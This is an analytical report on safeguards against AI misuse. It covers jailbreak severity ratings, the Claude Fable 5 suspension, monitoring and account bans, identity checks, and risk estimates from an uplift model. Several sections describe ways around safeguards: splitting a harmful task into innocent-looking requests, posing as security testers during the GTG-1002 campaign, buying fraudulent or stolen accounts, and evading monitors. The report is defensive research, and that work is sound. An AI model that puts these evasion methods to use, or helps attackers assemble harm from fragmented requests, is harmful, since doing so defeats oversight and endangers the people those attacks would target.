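Although the red teams for Models X and Y reported the same number, only Model X's developer can argue that even a complete failure of its safeguards would do limited harm. This is why Clymer and colleagues give full marks only to an answer as helpful as the helpful-only model's. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to let researchers use helpful-only models to measure how much a bypass reduces performance on tasks that really are harmful.

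The jailbreak tax is unreliable protection, because attackers can choose the bypasses that damage answers least. Nikolić and colleagues tested models from 2024, and more recent results suggest skilled attackers can avoid most of the tax. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search had a tax of less than 1 percent, and AISI's jailbreaks didn't seem to reduce the model's hacking ability either.

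### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most consequential argument so far about how severe a bypass is began in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and described it as safe for general use. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic says this model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The safety of a public release therefore depended on Fable 5's safeguards.

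In the month before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. It also gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any of its earlier models. Three weeks after launch, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model, though experts were still looking.

Researchers at Amazon found a smaller bypass that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and, on 12 June, placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

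Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. Anthropic says that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked routine defensive work inside the safety margin, but none of the underlying model's unusual abilities.

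Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. This second claim matters because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The 99 percent figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not other approaches to the same task.

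The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user may get much the same help from it. If Anthropic is right about the bypass, that help would do little harm, but the new classifier would also prevent little harm, and its main effect would be to inconvenience programmers.

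The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting a favourable opinion. If the researchers did think so highly of the old safeguards, the directive is harder to justify as a response to Fable 5's overall resistance to attack.

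Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also judges the bypass minor at most, though it acknowledges knowing very little about the details. In hindsight, the government probably overreacted. But on 12 June, officials had a report that the public version of an exceptionally capable hacking model could find flaws and write an exploit, which could have been the first sign of a much larger failure. According to Anthropic, its comparison with weaker models was part of the review that followed. A temporary restriction until someone had made that comparison would have been defensible. Basing the restriction on nationality was odd, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

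### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for bypasses that help with cyberattacks. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released Version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the system security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

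The framework scores a bypass from 0 to 3 on each of four components.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on what existing models and tools can do | The model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The bypass works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it | Without redesign, it works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
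| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to keep steering the model | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or specialized infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity, and the other two measure how likely someone is to find and use the bypass. The sum of the four scores determines a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a bypass that offers nothing new can't get a high rating by being easy to use.

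Two hypothetical bypasses show why a simple total would not be enough. Bypass A is a short prompt on a public forum. Any novice can use it to make the model overload one outdated kind of web server, but criminals already sell that service and other models will do it too. A team needed several weeks, a large budget and privileged access to find Bypass B. It makes the model almost as capable at finding unknown flaws and writing malware as it would be without safeguards, but a specialist has to guide the model throughout.

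| Component | Bypass A | Bypass B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 0 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Simple total | 6 | 6 |

The totals are equal, but almost any developer would want to fix B first. The special role of capability gain keeps A's rating down despite its two high scores and should keep B's up despite its two zeros. Tom's Hardware notes that a zero doesn't mean a developer can ignore the bypass. The Forum expects developers to handle such bypasses through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

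B's rating could also rise quickly. If someone published the bypass, its discovery score would rise from 0 to 3. If someone then wrote software to replace the specialist, its deployment score could also rise from 0 to 3, doubling the total to 12. Developers therefore need to rescore a bypass when circumstances like these change.

Ease of discovery may be the least reliable of the four scores. The score is lower if finding a bypass requires privileged access, but testers with grey-box access may find one that someone with an ordinary account could also have found. Nobody can tell whether the access was necessary until people without it have tried to find the same bypass.

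Anthropic's July draft has similar components but goes further in places. Scoring stops if the capability gain is zero. The capability gain is lower if only some of a jailbroken model's outputs work and an expert has to pick them out, so the draft accounts for at least part of the jailbreak tax. Reviewers can also raise the final level above the calculated one, but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow bypass revealed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software. This partly solves the problem of the criminal who needs help with only one step, because reviewers can raise the level despite a low score for breadth.

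The Forum's framework covers only cyberattacks, and it would be hard to extend to biological weapons. To score capability gain, a tester has to try the same task with other tools and compare the results. That can take minutes for a software exploit on an isolated test system, but for a biological protocol it could take weeks of laboratory work, some of which would be too dangerous to do.

The framework is also still a draft. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and invited public comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on it in the meantime.

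Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. Either way, companies that build the models are members of the body that decides how to rate failures of their safeguards. They know the subject well, but they also benefit when bypasses of their own models get low ratings. The most important score, capability gain, depends on a comparison that the developer is usually in the best position to run. An outside tester should repeat that comparison before anyone relies on a score of zero.

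### When other models offer the same help

If Anthropic's tests were sound, the Amazon bypass would score zero for capability gain. Anthropic's defence rested on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what attackers could already do without it. Blocking help in one model doesn't protect anyone if many other tools give the same help.

The Fable 5 case supports this argument well because Anthropic tested whether other models could give similar help. It gave the same tasks to at least eight other models, and all of them could write the exploit demonstration. One of the models that found the vulnerabilities, Kimi K2.7, has public weights, so an attacker can run it without a developer watching. If Fable 5 refused to find flaws that criminals can find with a free model, it would also hinder people who look for flaws in order to fix them.

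But the tests show only that weaker models could find the flaws that Amazon reported, which is a narrower conclusion than the one Anthropic drew. If Anthropic gave those models the same code that the Amazon researchers had used, someone had already narrowed the search for them. A weaker model might recognize a flaw in a given piece of code but fail to find it in a large, unfamiliar program. The Amazon researchers' results also show only the minimum that their technique can do. To show that the technique unlocked nothing unusual, a tester would have to use it on targets that only Fable 5's underlying model can handle, and see whether the safeguards still held.

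Even when the comparison with other models is sound, every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five companies' models all help with a certain attack. Each company can truthfully say that blocking the help would change nothing, because the other four models would still provide it. If all five act on this reasoning, the help stays available, although together they could have removed it. If they fixed their models one at a time, only the last fix would seem to have any benefit.

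The company with the weakest safeguards then sets the standard for everyone else. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's tests, so a competitor could excuse many of its own failures by pointing to it. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), argues instead that all developers should meet a common minimum, because an attacker refused by one model can move to the next, and one company's strong safeguards are therefore not enough. That seems the better response when the alternatives are models that companies still control, but it works less well against open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

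The baseline for comparison also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the bypass would have been severe. A model that finds the same flaw today gives an attacker no capability gain, because the flaw is well known and every security scanner detects it.

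For Log4Shell, a lower score makes sense because defenders now know about the flaw and can fix it. But a score can also fall to zero because attackers get better tools that let them cause the same harm without the bypass, while the flaws remain unfixed. In that case the danger hasn't fallen, since more people can now cause the harm. A rating based on capability gain alone doesn't distinguish between the two situations.

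Comparing each new model only with the best existing tools can hide a large increase in risk over several generations. Suppose existing tools can complete 40 of 100 test attacks, and each new model, once jailbroken, can complete three more than the best tool before it. Every developer can say that a bypass of its model adds little, but after ten such releases, attackers can complete 70 of the 100. OpenAI had a similar concern about small increases when it classed ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological risk.

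A moving baseline is still useful for deciding which bypass to fix first, because it shows which flaws give attackers something new. To decide whether a model is safe to release, a developer also needs a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do with the tools of a particular year or with no AI at all. In the example, a comparison with the original tools would show a gain of 30 tasks, while each comparison with the previous model would show a gain of only three.

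## How monitoring, bans and identity checks change the robustness needed

A filter that an attacker can beat once in 2,000 tries offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed. The same filter may be good enough if the developer notices the failed attempts, closes the account that sent them and makes a new account hard to get. Developers can therefore make up for weaker filters with better detection, but only if they can connect requests to a person and keep that person out. When users are anonymous and nobody monitors their traffic, the developer has to rely entirely on the filters and the model's own refusals.

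Suppose the filters flag 2,000 of an attacker's requests before the attacker finds a bypass, and the developer bans an account after 20 flagged requests. The attacker then needs 100 accounts. If identity checks mean each account takes five hours to open, the bans add 500 hours to the search, or about three months of full-time work. The table changes one part of this invented example at a time.

| Situation | Flagged requests | Accounts needed | Time per account | Time spent on accounts |
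|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2,000 | 100 | 5 hours | 500 hours |
| Anyone can open an account with an email address | 2,000 | 100 | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| The monitors notice only one attempt in 50 | 40 | 2 | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| The attacker buys a working bypass | Fewer than 20 | 1 | 5 hours | 5 hours |

The attacker's time is the number of flagged requests, divided by the number that leads to a ban, multiplied by the time each account takes to open. If an attack needs 2,000 flagged requests, accounts are banned after 20 flags, and each account takes five hours to open, the total is 500 hours. Doubling the flagged requests to 4,000 would raise it to 1,000 hours. So would banning accounts after 10 flags, or making each account take ten hours to open. A developer that doesn't know how to make its filters twice as strong may still be able to ban accounts sooner or make them slower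 to open.

Banning people sooner also means banning more honest users. If the filters wrongly flag one harmless request in 1,000, someone who sends 20,000 requests a year will collect about 20 flags and lose the account within the year. With a limit of five flags, they would lose it in about three months. A developer can avoid this by counting only flags that occur close together, or by having a person review the account before closing it, but both let attackers make more attempts before they are banned.

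Bans are least effective against someone who buys a bypass, because another person has already sent the 2,000 flagged requests it took to find it. The developer then has to detect the buyer's harmful conversations, or learn of the bypass some other way and patch it.

Monitoring is most useful when the search for a jailbreak triggers many flags. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had beaten leading classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but had triggered so many flags that ordinary accounts would probably have been closed. The institute therefore recommends detecting attacks across many requests.

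### How many requests an attack takes

Monitoring can also catch an attacker who already has a bypass, if the attack takes enough requests. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, first posted in January 2024, bases its plan on this. It assumes that a small group of non-experts would need the equivalent of many hours of advice to make a biological weapon, which means hundreds or perhaps thousands of requests.

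Suppose an attack takes 100 requests, and the monitors have a 5 percent chance of catching each one. The chance that all 100 go undetected is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent, so the developer has a 99.4 percent chance of catching the attacker before the end. A monitor that misses 19 out of 20 harmful requests would look useless in an ordinary filter test, but it could be a serious obstacle to this attack.

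The chance of catching someone depends heavily on how many requests they need. With the same 5 percent chance of catching each request, the developer would have a 79 percent chance of catching someone who needs 30 requests, but only a 40 percent chance if they need ten. Redwood Research acknowledges that a model might help a great deal with just a few very good answers, such as an idea the attackers would never have had. It doubts that such answers would help much with biological weapons, but says that people may disagree about the plan because they disagree about this.

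The calculation also assumes that each request has a separate chance of being caught. An attacker who has learned to evade the monitors may evade them every time. If one attacker in ten has such a method, about a tenth of attacks will succeed however many requests they take. Redwood Research proposes running several different monitors, some of which are given only the question or only the answer, so that one trick is unlikely to work on all of them. The monitors still have to be somewhat robust, and the weaker they are, the more the developer has to spend on human reviewers.

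That spending can be large. In the example, people review the most suspicious 0.1 percent of requests, which would be 1,000 a day for a service that gets a million. Redwood Research proposes reducing that number by removing most biology from the main model's training data and offering a separate biology model to verified customers, at perhaps five times the usual price. Reviewers also have to work quickly. If an attacker can send all 100 requests in an afternoon and the review takes three days, the ban will come too late, so the developer may have to suspend suspicious users until the review is finished.

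Even a 99.4 percent chance of stopping each attacker isn't enough if many people try, because about one in 200 independent attackers would get through. Redwood Research suggests a rule under which an AI company would either shut down its biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models. This is a sensible way to respond to a surge in attempts, but it only works if the monitors catch the first few attackers and someone tells the company about the FBI's investigations.

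Monitoring could miss more requests for help with cybercrime than with biological weapons and still keep the harm within the limit. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model mostly adds to the danger by making their work easier, and the damage grows with the amount of help they get. Redwood Research estimates that a developer might keep damage below $100 million if no more than 100,000 criminal requests succeed, whereas a few hundred successful requests could be too many for a biological weapon. The estimate dates from a time when models could do much less. A model that can break into a protected network by itself, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulation, might cause severe damage in one long session. The number of requests monitoring could miss would then be closer to the number for biological weapons.

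### Testing bans apart from filters

Clymer and colleagues advise against testing the whole system at once by banning red-teamers whenever the monitors catch them, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for bypasses, and the results then depend more on luck. The developer in their hypothetical example tests the filters and the bans separately and combines the results.

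In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them each time they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded hours. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts.

Suppose the second team needs an average of five hours to replace an account. If a member of the main team spends 60 hours on bypasses and would have lost eight accounts, the developer adds 40 hours and records a total of 100. The developer makes this adjustment at every point on the person's evasion-cost curve. After the adjustment, a slower team member who never attracts attention may turn out to be the more dangerous attacker.

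The second team can't lawfully use a stranger's stolen identity, forge a passport or buy access to a hijacked account, although a criminal might find these methods the easiest. If replacing an account lawfully takes five hours and buying a stolen one takes 15 minutes, the test will make bans look 20 times as effective as they are. Clymer and colleagues have experts adjust the results for illegal methods and suggest that existing studies may already contain the necessary figures. Fraud investigators would probably know more than AI experts about what these methods cost.

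The paper also says a developer needs to run this second test only once for each set of identity checks. That seems optimistic, because the price of a fraudulent account can fall while the checks stay the same. If a new reseller cuts the time per account from five hours to one, the time penalty in every earlier test is five times too large. Checking prices regularly would take little work compared with repeating the main test.

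Measuring everything in hours leaves out deterrence. In the developer's plan, a person reviews the worst incidents and reports the user to the authorities, and an attacker may fear arrest far more than losing five hours. Leaving out deterrence makes the estimate more conservative for people who have given their real names, but not for someone using a stolen identity, who has much less to fear.

Redwood Research proposes a test that treats monitoring as the main defence. Experts in biology and in language models try to get answers to a moderate number of varied requests, perhaps 50, without being caught. They know the general design of the defences and may practise on a copy built from open-weight models. The system passes only if each of several teams is very likely to be caught. This test shows whether a developer would notice an attack, while the approach of Clymer and colleagues shows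 how long an attack would take. Both are useful because a developer may notice an attacker quickly but be unable to stop them from coming back.

### Misuse spread over harmless-looking requests

Bans depend on flagged messages, and an attacker may be able to get help without sending any that deserve a flag. In January 2025, a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel after using ChatGPT. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that he hadn't asked directly how to build a bomb. His questions included whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which no reasonable filter would block. Fraudsters applying for remote jobs under false identities have asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants do.

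A developer needs to know how much such requests can add up to and whether anyone could detect the pattern. Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to measure both. A stateful defence remembers a user's earlier requests.

The imagined attacker has a weak model that answers anything and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions for the strong model, then has the weak model put the answers together. The uplift is the share of tasks completed this way minus the share the weak model completes alone.

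Most existing test questions can't measure this because they are either so easy that the weak model can answer them or so harmless that the strong model doesn't refuse them. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an older test to make them more dangerous, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained versions of Claude refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. This left 50 biology questions, about 1 percent of the candidates. They also made a set of cybersecurity questions, but the results below are for biology.

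| Model | Correct when asked directly | Best result from an ordinary jailbreak | Correct when the task was split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 percent | 18.7 percent | 50.6 percent |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 percent | 46.7 percent | 46.0 percent |
| o3 | 31.3 percent | 56.7 percent | 68.8 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 percent | 88.7 percent | 82.0 percent |

Splitting the task helped most against GPT-5, the model that answered the fewest questions when asked directly. It answered about 1 percent of the original questions but 48 percent of the smaller ones. Safeguards that screen for openly harmful requests may therefore push attackers towards splitting tasks without much reducing what they can get.

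The uplift is smaller than the table may suggest. The questions are multiple choice, and the weak model scores about as well as someone guessing. If there are four options, as in the older test, guessing would score about 25 percent, so GPT-5 added roughly 25 points, not 49. With only 50 questions, each is worth two points. The researchers also treated agreement between models as proof of a correct answer, but models can make the same mistake. Choosing an answer from a list is much easier than planning laboratory work, so the results don't show that someone could carry out a whole attack this way.

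Brown and colleagues measured detectability by how well a monitor could distinguish requests derived from the dangerous questions from requests derived from older questions that models readily answer. Their score is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful request as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1.

Llama Guard, a filter model published by Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split-up tasks. After the researchers trained it on examples of the same attacks, the scores rose to 0.89 and 0.76, but it was still worse at recognizing split-up tasks than ordinary jailbreaks.

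Brown and colleagues then had monitors judge users instead of single requests. They kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, out of as many as 400, and showed them to the monitor together. Showing only the most recent requests would be simpler, but the monitor would miss an attacker's harmful questions once enough harmless ones followed. Their method raised the trained Llama Guard's score only from 0.76 to 0.79. It raised the score of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because the larger model was better at identifying what the requests had in common.

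A score of 0.86 is still too low for automatic bans. If a service had a million users, ten of them attackers, a monitor that caught eight of the ten but wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 10,000 honest people. The developer could use it to choose which users' conversations to review, but would need stronger evidence before closing an account. In the tests, false alarms also rose sharply when harmful requests made up only a small part of an attacker's traffic.

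The method assumes that the developer can link all of a person's requests. If someone splits their questions among five accounts or three companies, each monitor gets only part of the pattern.

### What monitoring caught in the GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented case of an attack split up in this way is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

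The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and built software that split the work into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. They also claimed to work for security companies testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

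The safeguards that judged individual requests mostly failed, but monitoring of the activity as a whole eventually succeeded. Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained, though only after the group had launched its campaign. Over the next ten days, the company investigated how far the operation extended and banned accounts as it found them. It also warned the affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

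Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went undetected, but detection was too slow to prevent the first break-ins. In espionage, closing accounts after a theft protects only later victims. Here it couldn't undo the break-ins, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its continuing access to other teams.

The campaign was also unusually conspicuous. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could do by hand. An attacker working on a biological weapon might ask a few questions a day between laboratory sessions, and those would look much like a student's. The case is therefore better evidence about large automated attacks than about slow, careful ones. In response, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

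Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The total is weak evidence of how well monitoring works, because Anthropic can't count the accounts it missed and one person may have held several of the 832.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable 5 or the Mythos models. Attackers used its less protected models instead. This fits the view that strong safeguards lead attackers to use other models, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of that period, and the report would not include attacks that monitoring missed. The report also covers attempted biological misuse. According to WDBO, Anthropic blocked research that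 could have led to biological weapons and strengthened its newest models' safeguards against such research.

### Different safeguards for different users

A developer that knows who its users are can loosen the filters for some of them. For example, a hospital laboratory that has signed a contract and given its address has a better reason to ask about viruses than an anonymous visitor does, and much more to lose from misuse.

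Anthropic divided one model this way, into Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a strategy for the public version that depends on both filters and detection. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. It tried to make one very expensive to develop, and to detect and stop successful attacks quickly.

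With GPT-5.6, OpenAI likewise reserves the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities for trusted defenders. OpenAI's tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Giving defenders early access could therefore let them repair systems before attackers catch up. OpenAI expects this advantage to shrink as models get better at attacking.

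With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI separated public users from security teams more sharply. The public version, released in September 2026, refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to widen access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Security teams can then make requests that the public version refuses, and the public filters can be stricter because they no longer have to allow for those teams' work.

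But tiers make each privileged account more valuable to steal. Suppose bypassing the public filters takes 500 hours, while breaking into the email of one employee at a partner company takes 20. A sensible attacker will choose the email, and then won't need to bypass the filters. The developer's filter tests wouldn't reveal this, because the weak point is the partner's security. A developer should therefore monitor trusted users too, and test how easily someone could take over one of their accounts. For example, it could limit each partner to the computers and kinds of work it has registered, so that a thief's activity would stand out.

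### How attackers get round identity checks

In the starting example, an account took five hours to get. Real attackers can often get one in much less time, because other people specialize in supplying accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, collected answers from Claude to train their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies got it from resellers, which opened new accounts whenever Anthropic closed old ones. Anthropic says the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges, or nearly 700 per account. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

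These companies wanted training data, but a criminal seeking a weapon could buy access from the same kind of reseller. If each account is closed after 20 flags, a network of 20,000 accounts could send 400,000 flagged requests before all of them were closed, even if the reseller never replaced any. The buyer wouldn't spend five hours on each account, or even know when one closed.

Resellers also make monitoring less reliable. The large network mixed the AI companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, so one account's history could contain requests from many people. A monitor that stores each account's most suspicious requests might combine harmless questions from ten people into an alarming pattern, or miss one attacker who spreads questions over 50 accounts.

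Anthropic caught these campaigns by comparing accounts. Accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, though it had reached over 13 million exchanges by the end. As with GTG-1002, the scale of the activity helped Anthropic detect it, and someone who needs only 100 answers would leave far fewer traces.

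The company has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. All three groups have good reasons to want cheap or special access, which is probably why impostors posed as them.

Someone who steals an account can avoid identity checks because the rightful owner has already passed them. Anthropic describes criminals who stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The developer would have seen a known customer with a normal payment history, and may not have been able to detect the theft until the account's behaviour changed or the owner complained. Banning the account would also have punished the owner.

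Monitoring requires records as well as customers' identities, and some customers don't want the developer to keep any records. A live filter can still check their requests one by one, but without stored conversations, nobody can look back for patterns or find out who else used a newly discovered bypass. For Fable 5, Anthropic required all customers to accept 30 days of data retention, and said that the change carried real costs for its business. Thirty days would be enough to investigate a burst of attacks, but if someone worked on a weapon for six months, most of their conversations could be deleted before they finished, unless the developer kept suspicious ones for longer.

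Finally, a developer may verify a customer without learning what it needs to know. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* reports that when the US government barred foreign nationals from the two models in June 2026, Anthropic couldn't apply the restriction reliably in real time. A credit card or a work email address doesn't show whether someone is a citizen. When a business builds Claude into its own product, Anthropic may know the business but not the product's users.

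The law firm Greenberg Traurig concludes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers need to consider whether to have controls on users' nationality. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) found no support for rumours that Fable 5 would return with compulsory identity checks. The checks that Anthropic has described apply only to particular programmes and kinds of account, so they can't impose the five-hour barrier in the example on every user.

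### Objections from privacy and access

Monitoring across requests means that a company stores users' conversations and that strangers may read some of them, including ones about illnesses, marriages and employers' secrets. Redwood Research accepts that this loss of privacy could prevent developers from using its plan on their main models. It suggests removing some personal details before anyone reviews a conversation, and telling users plainly that what they send to powerful models isn't private, much like emails to a contractor.

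The comparison with a contractor works for a company that can negotiate terms or hire someone else, but less well for a teenager asking about depression. Stored conversations can also leak, and governments can demand them, even if the developer collected them only to find terrorists. A better reply is to monitor closely only where the danger justifies it. If a separate model handles advanced biology, the developer can keep detailed records of its users and leave most other conversations alone. This is harder for cyberattacks, since the same programming skills serve both honest and criminal users, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could separate them.

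Identity checks exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Some have no passport, live in a country the developer doesn't serve, or have good reason to fear giving their name. Independent researchers may lack an employer or university to vouch for them. The order of June 2026 was especially crude because it covered green-card holders and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, whatever they used the models for.

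Developers can reduce this harm by asking for identification only when someone wants a dangerous capability, and by giving everyone else a slightly weaker model. OpenAI and Anthropic already let users continue on a less capable model after a block. Most people would lose little, but an independent biologist who needs the help that the public version refuses would lose more. Developers should offer that person another way to qualify, such as a recommendation from established scientists or supervised access for one project.

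Users also need protection from mistaken bans, since losing an account can interrupt their work or research. Temporary suspension, human review and a chance to appeal would limit the damage. These steps cost money and give real attackers a little more time, so a developer should include the delay when it estimates how quickly its bans work.

These measures make misuse harder even for criminals who buy stolen accounts, because finding a reseller, paying for access and trusting that the seller isn't working with the police takes more effort than opening an account in three minutes. The resellers do partly support the objection that the measures burden honest users while serious criminals get around them. Whether the extra effort deters enough criminals depends on how many there are and how much effort they will make, which neither a filter test nor a ban test can measure.

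## From test results to an estimate of risk

Suppose a red team needs 60 days of work on bypasses to get 60 dangerous answers from an AI model. Whether that is enough protection depends on how long real attackers will keep trying and how much the answers would help them. Clymer and colleagues combine such a test result with experts' estimates of both in an "uplift model", a short calculation of the harm per year that a release is expected to add. They then use this model as the basis for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the risk stays below a stated level.

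### The uplift model

The calculation has seven inputs. Only the last comes from testing the safeguards.

| Input | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt, in deaths or money | Experts on the threat |
| T | Time an attacker puts in before stopping, with probability density f(t) | Experts on the threat |
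| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds with no AI model | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unsafeguarded (helpful-only) model | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Number of dangerous answers an attacker can use per day | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get r answers | The red team's evasion-cost curves |

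An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. The yearly risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over attackers who give up at different times. Multiplying it by *a* gives the expected number of successful attacks per year, and multiplying that by *D* gives the expected damage.

The developer calculates R for a world without the AI model, using p_none, and for a world with the safeguarded model, using a third curve, p_post. The uplift is the difference:

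U = R(post) − R(none)

The paper's equation for R(none) contains p_pre where the definitions require p_none, which must be a misprint. Taken literally, the equation would set the background risk equal to the harm from an unsafeguarded model, so almost any safeguarded release would seem to make the world safer.

Nobody estimates p_post directly. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards only slow an attacker down, so that the same answers are just as useful when they arrive late:

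p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker who can use two answers a day works through 60 answers in 30 days. If getting those answers past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 90 as they would have had on day 30 with an unsafeguarded model.

### A worked case

Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack. Half of them stop after 30 days, 40 percent after 60 days and 10 percent after 120 days. With an unsafeguarded model, anyone who lasts 30 days has a 5 percent chance of success. With the safeguards, they must last 90 days to have the same chance. With no AI model, anyone who lasts 120 days has a 1 percent chance.

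| Attackers | Chance of success with no AI model | With the unsafeguarded model | With the safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 percent who stop at 30 days | 0 | 5 percent | 0 |
| The 40 percent who stop at 60 days | 0 | 5 percent | 0 |
| The 10 percent who stop at 120 days | 1 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Average over all attackers | 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Yearly risk from 20 attempts | 0.02D | 1.0D | 0.1D |

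On average, one attack would succeed every 50 years with no AI model, one every year with the unsafeguarded model, and one every ten years with the safeguarded model. Safeguards cut the uplift from 0.98D to 0.08D, or by about 92 percent. This percentage doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the damage, because both multiply every figure in the bottom row equally. A developer can therefore be more certain of how much its safeguards help than of how much risk remains, but it needs an estimate of the remaining risk to decide whether to release the model.

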